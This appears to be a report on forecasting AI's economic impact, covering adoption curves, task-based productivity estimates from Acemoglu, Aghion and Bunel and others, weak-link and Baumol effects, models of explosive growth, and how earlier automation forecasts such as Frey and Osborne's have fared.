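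The comparison with electricity still holds for reorganisation. A worker can open a chatbot in a minute, but a hospital that wants AI to handle referrals has to reassign work, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A shortage of computing power could also slow adoption by raising prices just as firms want to use AI more heavily. A reasonable forecast is that light use will spread within a few years and deep use will take perhaps a decade or more, with large differences between industries.

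### Fit an adoption curve

Adoption usually follows an S-curve, so forecasters often fit a logistic curve:

a = K/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here a is the share of firms using AI at time t, K is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and m is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, ln(a/(1 − a)) follows a straight line that rises by k every year and passes zero at the midpoint, so two observations are enough to fit the curve.

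1. In mid-November 2025 adoption was 17.3%, which gives ln(0.173/0.827) = −1.56.
2. In late September 2026 it was 24.6%, which gives ln(0.246/0.754) = −1.12.
3. The rise of 0.44 took 0.88 years, so k is about 0.50 a year.
4. The remaining 1.12 takes another 2.2 years, so the midpoint is December 2028.
5. At the end of 2030, two years after the midpoint, adoption is 1/(1 + e^(−1.03)), or 74%.

The curve puts adoption at 21% in early May 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17–20% between December and May, so adoption rose more slowly than the curve in the first half of the period and faster in the second.

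Small errors in the readings change the results a lot. If the first reading were 18.3% instead of 17.3%, the midpoint would move five months later and the result for 2030 would fall from 74% to 67%. The next table keeps the latest reading at 24.6% and varies the midpoint.

| Midpoint | Speed (k) | Firms using AI at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.89 | 94% |
| End of 2028 | 0.50 | 73% |
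| End of 2029 | 0.34 | 59% |
| End of 2030 | 0.26 | 50% |
| End of 2032 | 0.18 | 41% |

Less than a year of comparable data is too little to rule out most of these rows. The first requires adoption to speed up sharply and immediately, while the last requires it to slow to about a third of its recent pace. The ceiling is just as uncertain. If only 60% of firms ever find a use for AI, fitting the same two observations puts the midpoint in spring 2027 and adoption at 54% at the end of 2030. Because an earlier midpoint can go with lower adoption in 2030, a forecaster should state both the midpoint and the ceiling.

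The fitted curve tracks the share of firms using AI, but the effect on output depends on how much work AI does. Weighting firms by employment raised adoption from 18% to 32%, about as much as the curve rises in a year and a half. But firms that use AI may use it for only part of the work it could usefully do, which lowers the estimate. Suppose 73% of firms use AI in 2030 and employ 73% of workers. If AI does 20% of the work it could usefully do in those firms, it does about 15% of such work across the economy. If it does 60%, the figure is 44%. The estimate triples between these two cases, and nobody yet has a good data series for estimating how much of that work AI does within firms.

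## Add up the effect on output

Once forecasters have decided how much work AI will do, they usually convert that into an effect on output with a single multiplication. Two influential forecasts from 2024 used the same multiplication, but one result was ten times the other.

### From cheaper tasks to a larger economy

The multiplication rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity becomes cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by that activity's share of GDP times the percentage fall in its cost. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and software cuts its cost by 10%. The same books now take 10% less labour and equipment, which frees 0.2% of the economy's resources to make something else, so TFP rises by 0.2%. A forecaster doesn't have to trace where those resources go because, if prices reflect costs, an hour of work is worth about the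 same wherever it ends up.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to a task-based model, which treats output as the result of many tasks that people or machines can do. The TFP gain is then a product of four numbers:

share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that firms can profitably do with AI × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs

A task is "exposed" if AI could do a large part of it, and better-paid tasks count for more. The last number adjusts for the fact that AI saves labour but not the offices and equipment a task also uses. If labour makes up 53.5% of a task's cost and AI saves 27% of the labour, the task's cost falls by 14.4%.

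Acemoglu's inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, a gain of 6.8%. In an American economy of just over $30 trillion, the smaller gain is worth about $200 billion a year and the larger about $2 trillion.

Output should rise by somewhat more than TFP, because higher productivity makes investment more attractive. If capital earns a third of income and eventually grows as fast as output, the output gain g equals the TFP gain plus g/3, so g is 1.5 times the TFP gain. The two forecasts then imply 1.0% and 10.3% more output.

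### Which inputs explain the tenfold gap

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator updated in November 2026, compares the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Exposed tasks worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
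| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | 100% |

The last column gives the logarithm of each ratio as a share of the total. Percentage points would be misleading because the inputs multiply, so the effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Tripling exposure adds 1.3 points to Acemoglu's result if done first and 4.6 if done last.

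The first two inputs explain about 80% of the gap. Aghion and Bunel therefore disagree with Acemoglu mainly about how much of the economy AI will reach, and much less about how much it saves where firms use it. They don't really disagree about the labour share, since they took their 57% from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper. They also tried the lowest and highest values they found in the literature, which gave estimates ranging from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

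### How much work is exposed

Acemoglu's 20% comes from ratings published in 2023 by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted work tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do. Arnon (2025) used the same ratings in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon got 40% because the paper weighted the ratings differently.

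| Share of the task AI could do | Acemoglu's weight | Arnon's weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50–90% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Eloundou and colleagues had also scored the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read these scores as the share of each task that AI could do and counted only tasks above half, which excluded the middle category. Arnon's weights follow the original definitions, so 40% is the better reading of the data. This change alone doubles Acemoglu's result to 1.3%. The ratings are still people's judgements about 2023 models, and today's models can do more.

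The 60% is harder to defend. Aghion and Bunel took it from *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), an International Monetary Fund study that scores occupations by how far the abilities they require overlap with ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition. These scores only rank occupations, and Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that they can't show how many workers are exposed in absolute terms. Turning a ranking into a share requires a cut-off. If the cut-off is the median occupation, half of all occupations count as exposed however little AI can do. A whole job also counts as exposed even if AI could help with only part of it. With 40% instead of 60%, Aghion and Bunel's total falls from 6.8% to 4.6%.

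### How much of it is worth automating

Both profitability figures are based on one study of computer vision, *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked workers how accurate a system would have to be at each of 414 visual tasks. They then estimated what such a system would cost and compared that with the pay it would replace.

In one example, a bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their job, so a camera system could save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. Across American businesses, firms would save money by automating 23% of visual work, measured by pay. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, 80% of visual tasks are technically feasible to automate, so the main obstacle is the cost of adapting a system to each firm. Visual tasks account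 for only 1.6% of pay, but Acemoglu applied the 23% figure to every kind of exposed work.

The 23% estimate is also based on each firm building its own system. If one system could serve the whole economy, 88% of visual work would be worth automating. Language models are closer to this case, because a bakery can subscribe to the same chatbot as a bank. Svanberg and colleagues expect language models to carry over between settings more easily than vision systems do, though many firms would still have to adapt them to specialised work. The share of work worth automating with generative AI is therefore probably between 23% and 88%.

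Aghion and Bunel took their 50% from the same study's ten-year projection, assuming that AI systems would get 22% cheaper every year, as computing had. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80%. But a system's cost also includes data and engineers' time, which may not get cheaper as fast as computing.

Another problem with multiplying the 50% by the full 40% saving is that, as AI gets cheaper, the tasks that become profitable to hand over are those where it costs only slightly less than people. A firm that replaces $6 of a clerk's work with a $5.90 AI service saves 10 cents, even if the task no longer takes any of the clerk's time. The four-factor product includes the labour saved but not the cost of the AI. The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that if firms switch a task to machines when the two costs are equal, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain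 comes afterwards, if the machine keeps getting cheaper or better.

### How much AI saves on each task

Acemoglu got his 27% by averaging two results published in 2023, a 40% gain for professionals who wrote with ChatGPT and a 14% gain for customer service workers. Aghion and Bunel used a later figure of about 25% for the customer service workers and added a 56% gain for programmers, which raised the average to 40%. All three studies tested tools from before GPT-4 that helped a person do the work, not agents that could do the whole job.

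Agents may save far more than the 27% of labour in Acemoglu's calculation, but even a very large speed-up has a limited effect on the total. If AI made people ten times as fast, it would save 90% of the labour, which would raise his result only to 2.2%.

Acemoglu thinks even a 27% labour saving is too high for the coming decade. The early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is easy to recognise. In hard tasks, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, the right action depends on a lot of context and there may be no reliable measure of success. Allowing for this lowers his forecast of the TFP gain by a fifth, to at most 0.53%. The forecast falls by this much if, for example, a quarter of the affected work is hard and AI saves only 5.4% of the labour there. The average saving is then 0.75 × 27% + 0.25 × 5.4% = 21.6%, a fifth less than 27%.

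His reasoning still holds where feedback is slow or misleading. But how difficult a task is for people is a poor guide to whether it belongs in the hard group, since AI has solved famous math problems whose answers a computer can check.

### Savings that grow as models improve

The calculations so far use a fixed saving for the whole decade. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested how the saving changes with better models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract. Merali assigned each person at random to one of 13 language models or to no AI. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if an expert graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

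People with AI earned 81% more per minute before bonuses because they finished faster. Each additional year of model progress cut the time they took by another 8%. Training compute grew much faster, rising about sixfold a year over the same period.

On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, the best models scored above 6 out of 7 for quality without human help. People who used AI averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had, so those with the best models produced worse work than the models did alone. A firm could therefore pay for a much better model and see little improvement in quality unless it also changed how its staff used the model.

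Merali then extended the time savings over a decade. If tasks keep taking 8% less time every year, after five years a worker with AI is 1.813/0.92⁵ = 2.75 times as productive as one without it, a gain of 175%. Merali used this five-year gain as the average for the decade and multiplied it by Acemoglu's exposure and labour share, which gives 0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 ≈ 20%.

That result is much too high for two reasons. Merali left out the share of tasks that are profitable to automate, on the grounds that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's pay, but adapting the model to the firm also costs money. The calculation also uses a productivity gain of 175% where the formula needs a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the time to do the same work, a saving of 64%.

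| Version of the calculation | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Merali's original | 20% |
| With a saving of 64% | 7.2% |
| With a saving of 64%, and half of exposed tasks profitable | 3.6% |
| With a saving of 64%, and 23% of exposed tasks profitable | 1.7% |

The original 20% would be about right if customers bought 2.75 times as much of the exposed work at the old prices, which is hard to imagine for audits or management reports.

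The experiment also has weaknesses. The 8% trend is barely statistically significant, and Merali extends it well beyond the models tested. Participants used a text chatbot with few tools, and the gains on tasks that required other software were too small to distinguish from zero. Agents can now use such software themselves, so that result is probably out of date. The forecast also uses the saving at the midpoint of the decade, 64%, which makes it slightly lower than the trend implies for year ten, when the saving would reach 76%.

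Merali's experiment is still better evidence for the cost saving than the 2023 studies, because it covers several professions and many models. Even without further progress, an 81% productivity gain means a cost saving of 45%, well above Acemoglu's 27%.

### The product with newer inputs

The next table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and changes them separately, then together. The labour share stays at 53.5%.

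| Exposed | Profitable | Saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 23% | 45% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 23% | 45% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 50% | 45% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 50% | 64% | 6.8% |

The last row gives the same total as Aghion and Bunel's forecast but uses lower exposure and a higher saving. A range of about 2–7% is easier to defend today than 0.66%. The profitable share is the weakest input, because nobody has repeated Svanberg's study for language models at current prices. The upper end is also somewhat high, because it applies the full saving to tasks that have only just become profitable.

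### When the gain arrives

The product gives the gain once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable. Dividing it by ten to get an annual figure assumes that adoption takes exactly ten years and happens at a steady pace. Arnon instead multiplies the long-run gain by an adoption rate that rises over time, based on how computers, the internet and cloud computing spread. Arnon also assumes that the labour saving grows from 25% to 40% over the coming decades.

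In this forecast, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The contribution then fades as firms run out of profitable tasks to automate. AI raises TFP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Nearly all of this is a level effect, but annual growth stays just under 0.04 percentage points higher because the industries that use AI most also tend to have faster productivity growth and make up a growing share of the economy.

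A forecaster who copies this method has to define adoption carefully. Arnon's rate is the share of *profitable* tasks that firms have moved to AI. The share of all firms that use AI is low partly because some firms can't profit from it. Multiplying by both that share and the 23% would therefore count that obstacle twice.

Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast without the formula, by assuming that AI will match an earlier technology. Growth in labour productivity rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and from 1.4% to 2.2% in America's digital boom after 1995. Repeating those increases for ten years would raise output per hour by 8–14%. This range includes the 10.3% that their 6.8% TFP gain implies once capital has adjusted, so the two methods roughly agree. But they compared AI only with technologies that succeeded, and chose the decade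 in which the gains would arrive. Growth also fell back after both booms, to 1.4% in Europe and 1.0% in America.

### Which way the formula errs

| Simplification | Likely effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| AI's abilities stay as they were when the studies took place | Too low |
| People do the same set of tasks as today | Too low |
| AI creates no new products | Too low |
| AI does not speed up invention | Too low |
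| The quality of existing products stays the same | Either |
| AI and the reorganisation it requires cost nothing | Too high |
| People whose time AI saves find equally productive work | Too high |
| Weak competition among AI suppliers does not hold back growth | Too high |
| A rule for small changes also works for large ones | Either |

The formula gives only a level effect, so its most important omission over long periods is faster invention, which could have a growth effect. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound for this reason. Arnon is more cautious and allows that AI could either speed up or slow innovation.

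Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, because an activity's share of the economy changes as it gets cheaper. Suppose a task makes up 10% of all costs and AI halves its cost, saving 5%. If people buy the same amount of it as before, a second halving saves only another 2.5% of the original total. A forecaster who used the 10% share again would count 5%, twice the true saving. If people buy far more of the work once it is cheaper, its share can grow, and the forecast is then too low.

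The largest gain this formula can produce is 53.5%. That is the result if AI could do every task, every firm could profit from it and nobody had to work (1 × 1 × 1 × 0.535). An economy that grew by 15% a year would exceed that gain in just over three years, so a forecaster can't use a small result from the formula to refute a prediction of explosive growth.

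## Allow for the work that AI does not do

The four-factor product adds up tasks one at a time, so it can't show what happens when AI makes some tasks almost free and leaves the rest unchanged. A hospital with instant diagnoses still needs people to wash and feed its patients, and that slower work limits how many patients it can take.

Economists describe this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is above 1, output can keep growing even when the amount of some tasks stays fixed, but if it is below 1, the scarce task limits output no matter how much of the others gets done. Economists call a necessary task that AI doesn't speed up a weak link.

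### What free work is worth

Imagine an economy with 100 equally important tasks and one worker on each. Labour is the only input. If the elasticity is 0.5, total output is

100/(1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀₀)

where y₁ is the amount of the first task, and so on. At first every y is 1, and so is total output.

If AI takes over 50 of the tasks and does unlimited amounts of them at no cost, the terms for those tasks fall to zero. If the displaced workers do nothing, the remaining terms still add up to 50, and output is 100/50 = 2. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has two workers, the terms add up to 25, and output is 100/25 = 4. For any share s of tasks that AI does, output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level if the displaced workers do nothing and to 1/(1 − s)² times if they move.

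| Share of tasks AI does | Workers stay, elasticity 0.5 | Workers move, elasticity 0.5 | Workers stay, elasticity 0.3 | Workers move, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

In this table, if AI could do unlimited amounts of half the economy's work, output would rise fourfold at most, and by only about a third in the worst case. The real result should lie between the case where displaced workers stay in their old occupations and the case where they move to new ones, since a programmer can retrain as a nurse but would need time to do it.

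At 100% automation, the formula divides by zero. Human labour would no longer limit output, but output wouldn't become infinite. It would instead depend on how fast the economy could add chips, robots, power stations and materials, all of which could help produce more of the same. At 99%, the people doing the last task still limit output. Once AI is free everywhere else, output grows only as fast as those people become more productive or more numerous.

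Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that even full automation can't raise output more than tenfold if AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task. They estimated that all the computing hardware then in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

### Baumol's cost disease

In practice AI gets better gradually. Suppose it does the same 50 tasks, the workers in the other 50 stay there, and AI's output in each of its tasks doubles every year.

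| Year | AI's output per task | Total output | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.94 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.00 | 0.1% |

This AI is the doubling learner from the start of the report. Although it never slows down, the economy around it can at most double.

The share of spending that goes to AI's tasks also falls, from half at the start to 20% after two years and 0.1% after ten, because their prices fall faster than their quantities rise. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. A string quartet still needs the same number of players and minutes to perform a piece, but its players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will find other jobs. Concerts therefore become expensive compared with factory goods. As slow-improving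 activities take a larger share of spending, the whole economy's growth rate moves towards theirs.

A computer chip today, for example, has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that information technology's share of income in American business has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

Baumol's cost disease has been mild overall. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) compared prices and spending across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, but this slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

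One reason may be that machines keep taking over new tasks, whereas AI in the example never does more than its original 50. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), this expansion outweighs the Baumol effect, so the share of income going to capital rises even when the elasticity is below 1.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti wanted to measure how much of past growth came from that spread. They had official data on output, capital and labour, but nobody had recorded which tasks machines did in 1950. So they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

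Combining this with the official data, Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Capital received 35% of income on average, so the gap contributed 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.3 points a year to TFP growth. Everything else contributed about −0.1 points, which gives the official figure of 1.2%.

They also calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had only ever done the tasks they did in 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth since then would not have happened. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that their share of income fell almost to zero, as in the Baumol example.

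This is the best evidence so far that growth depends on giving machines new tasks, but it relies heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the 3.6-point gap in private business shrinks to 0.1 points and most of the historical result disappears. The draft is marked preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the measurement many times to check its consistency.

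The other weak point is the elasticity, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly give 0.3 to 0.7, but Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for single tasks must be lower, because those studies also capture firms' ability to shift tasks to machines. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour. If AI does 90% of tasks and workers move to the rest, output rises 27-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, 66-fold at 0.45 and almost 50-million-fold at 0.87. The last figure is not credible, and mainly shows that the assumption of free, unlimited AI stops being realistic as the elasticity approaches 1.

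Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI could do unlimited amounts of all the thinking work that people do at a computer. They take this work to be a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by less than 20%. But that calculation assumes the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were as productive as existing workers, the gain would be about 48%, even with no new machines.

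### Two projected paths

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti build a model in which output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines. Better machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks. They assume that ideas get harder to find at the rate already estimated for the American economy. Their figure for how fast people improve at their own tasks, 0.5% a year, is a judgement.

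In the first version, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend.

In the second version, every industry becomes like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

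Jones and Tonetti run each version under each of three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do everything, 3% of tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow version, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so someone who uses that version to forecast 2050 can ignore whether AI will ever do everything.

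The slow version is also close to a tipping point. The model has an index of how strongly growth feeds on itself, and growth explodes if the index is above 1. The index is 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. A slightly higher rate of automation would raise the slow version's index above 1, though this would make little difference for decades.

The fast version's dates already look wrong. It implies growth of about 5% in 2026, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated in July 2026, finds American output growth still around its historical average. A similar acceleration could begin later.

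### Which tasks hold out, and for how long

Critics of the slow version say it treats AI too much like earlier machines. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Coey would also include digital workers in the model, whose number grows with investment, to relieve the shortage of human labour.

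The simple example shows why the first objection is strong. When AI does 90% of tasks and workers don't switch tasks, output is ten times as high and all the income goes to the tenth of workers who still have a task, so each earns 100 times as much as before. A robot that could do one of those jobs would be extremely valuable, so engineers would concentrate on building one. But high pay doesn't guarantee that they would succeed quickly, and Coey admits that suggesting changes to a model is much easier than building a better one.

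Many of the remaining tasks are physical. According to Moravec's paradox, tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues formally that human labour stays necessary even with unlimited computing power if at least one essential physical task would take an infinite amount of computing to automate. An infinite requirement is hard to accept, since a human brain does all of these tasks with finite resources. The paper's other case, in which computing power is limited and automation takes a very large but finite amount of it, is much more plausible for a forecast to 2040.

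Robots could remove the physical bottleneck, and AI could help to design them. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, describes how AI might test robots in simulation and invent better grippers. Jones, who also co-wrote the weak-links paper, expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

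Some work may stay human however good robots get, because customers want people to do it. Jones notes that a phone can beat the best chess player alive, yet chess played by people has never been more popular. Such work probably wouldn't hold back the production of steel or medicine, but it could take a growing share of spending and slow measured growth through the Baumol effect.

Timing matters as much as the final outcome. Raising the share of tasks that AI does from 90% to 99%, with an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who move, raises output a hundredfold. Growth averages 58% a year if that takes ten years, and about 10% if it takes fifty.

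### Models in which growth explodes

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak in a year. Several well-known models produce explosive growth, but only under the assumption that human labour no longer limits it.

| Model | Assumption that makes growth explode |
|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) | AI does every task in producing both goods and ideas |
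| Models reviewed by Trammell and Korinek (2020) | Capital can replace labour well enough, in production or in research |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can replace workers across the economy, and investment can add more AI workers |
| GATE | Enough computing power eventually automates every task |
| Nordhaus | The elasticity between information capital and other inputs is above 1 |

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a task model much like the one above. Their model allows explosive growth, but as Erdil and Besiroglu explain, the Baumol effect can keep growth limited even when automation is nearly complete. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed a wide variety of models, whose results range from modestly faster growth to infinite output within a finite time.

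Erdil and Besiroglu make the fullest case. Their main argument starts from the fact that an economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more people. If AI can do what people do, investment can increase every important input. If it doubles them all, including research effort, output would double even without new ideas. By the usual estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, the extra research also raises productivity by about 25%, so output rises 2.5-fold. That leaves more to invest than before, and growth speeds up. The argument still holds if doubling the physical inputs raises output only 1.6-fold, which allows for some shortage of land or energy.

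A second argument does not depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of how much computing a human brain does to put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000 in 2023. In their model, an economy that invests 20% of its output would then grow 30% a year. But if the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Chips have become cheaper since 2023, which strengthens the argument, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

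Erdil and Besiroglu take the robot objection seriously but think it unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, so steady automation produces slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end. Suppose that, in the example with workers who move, AI takes over another 2% of all tasks every year. Output grows by 4% in the first year, by 9% in the year after AI reaches the halfway point, and by 56% in the year after it reaches 90%. Even so, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even.

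*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI that anyone can run online, connects spending on AI to computing power, automation and output. It includes weak links by keeping the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, and users can choose whether displaced workers move to other tasks. The share of tasks that AI can do rises by the same amount each time the computing power used for training grows tenfold. If full automation needs 10,000 times as much computing power as the point where automation starts to spread, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks that were left at that point.

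That rule always ends at 100%. Users can make investors in the model doubt that full automation will come, but they can't make it impossible. *GATE* is useful for studying how fast an economy might change if AI can eventually do everything, but it isn't evidence that AI can. Its growth is probably too fast because it doesn't distinguish physical from mental tasks, leaves out shortages of data, and assumes a planner who invests for the good of society as a whole. However, it also leaves out any effect of AI on research outside AI, which would speed growth up.

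In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes if machines eventually do every task. Their model differs from the explosive models mostly in when the last weak links disappear. Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the vast majority of these links must disappear before growth speeds up much. A forecaster who predicts 30% growth by some date should therefore name the hardest necessary tasks and say what will be doing them by then.

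### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for signs in economic data that such an acceleration was approaching. In his model, growth can explode even if people keep some tasks, because an elasticity above 1 means the economy can manage with relatively little human work. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital becoming 10% more productive every year, growth took about 70 years to explode.

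His 2017 draft applied six tests to American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now follows three of them, along with other indicators, and rates each as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Not followed |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
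| Rising share of income for capital | Positive | Strong |
| Accelerating ratio of capital to output | Negative | Not followed |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive | Mild to strong, depending on the measure |
| Fast productivity growth missing from the statistics | Negative | Not followed |

Nordhaus counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity. In his simulation, growth reached that rate when capital received about 80% of income. At the recent pace of increase, capital's share would not reach 80% until about 2100, so even a positive test implied that the acceleration was far off.

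Of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's 12 indicators, two show strong evidence of a transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. Its rating for real interest rates has moved from neutral in the earlier edition to mild. Real interest rates could rise ahead of fast growth, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save.

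An indicator can earn the top rating, "strong", just by continuing an old trend, because the lab compares it with what would have been normal if that trend had stopped in 2010. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing long upward trends. Productivity growth, which matters most for a forecast of output, shows no break in its trend.

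Capital's share of income may also be a poor warning sign of accelerating growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, it can stay near 36% while growth accelerates, because it falls as machines improve and rises as they take on new tasks. The share can also rise for reasons other than faster growth, such as housing.

Investment data suggest higher expectations for AI than output data do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, starts from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025 and the forecast that they would invest about twice that in 2026. It calculates that spending on this scale makes sense if the firms expect a possible boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. Investors can be wrong, and weak links elsewhere in the economy would limit how much a boom in one sector raises total output.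 If the AI sector were 2% of the economy, the elasticity were 0.5 and workers did not move between sectors, total output would rise by about 1.3%.

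## Check how earlier forecasts have fared

Anyone whose forecast relies on weak links has to specify which tasks will be hard for machines. Economists have published guesses about this since 2013, and enough time has passed to check the early ones.

### Jobs at risk

The most famous guess came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47% of American jobs at high risk of computerisation. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then trained an algorithm to distinguish the two groups using nine official ratings of what each occupation requires, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. They counted every job in an occupation that scored above 70% as high-risk.

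The nine ratings stood for three kinds of work that Frey and Osborne expected to be hard to automate: handling objects in cramped or untidy places, doing creative work, and dealing with people.

Frey and Osborne's 47% was an estimate of the share of jobs that machines might become able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. They left open how many of those jobs firms would automate. Many readers still took the figure as a forecast of job losses. By that standard it was badly wrong, since American payrolls grew from about 136 million in 2013 to about 158 million at the end of 2025.

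Even as a forecast of what machines would be able to do, the paper has a mixed record. It gave writers, mathematicians and developers of application software a 4–5% chance of automation, and roofers 90%. AI has since learned to write, program and prove theorems, while people still install roofs. The need for creativity was a much smaller obstacle to automation than Frey and Osborne expected. They were closer to right about the difficulty of handling objects, though their ratings didn't capture how hard roofing is for a robot.

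Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) looked at individual workers' tasks and put the figure at 9%. For example, Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only about a quarter of those clerks did their jobs without any teamwork or face-to-face contact.

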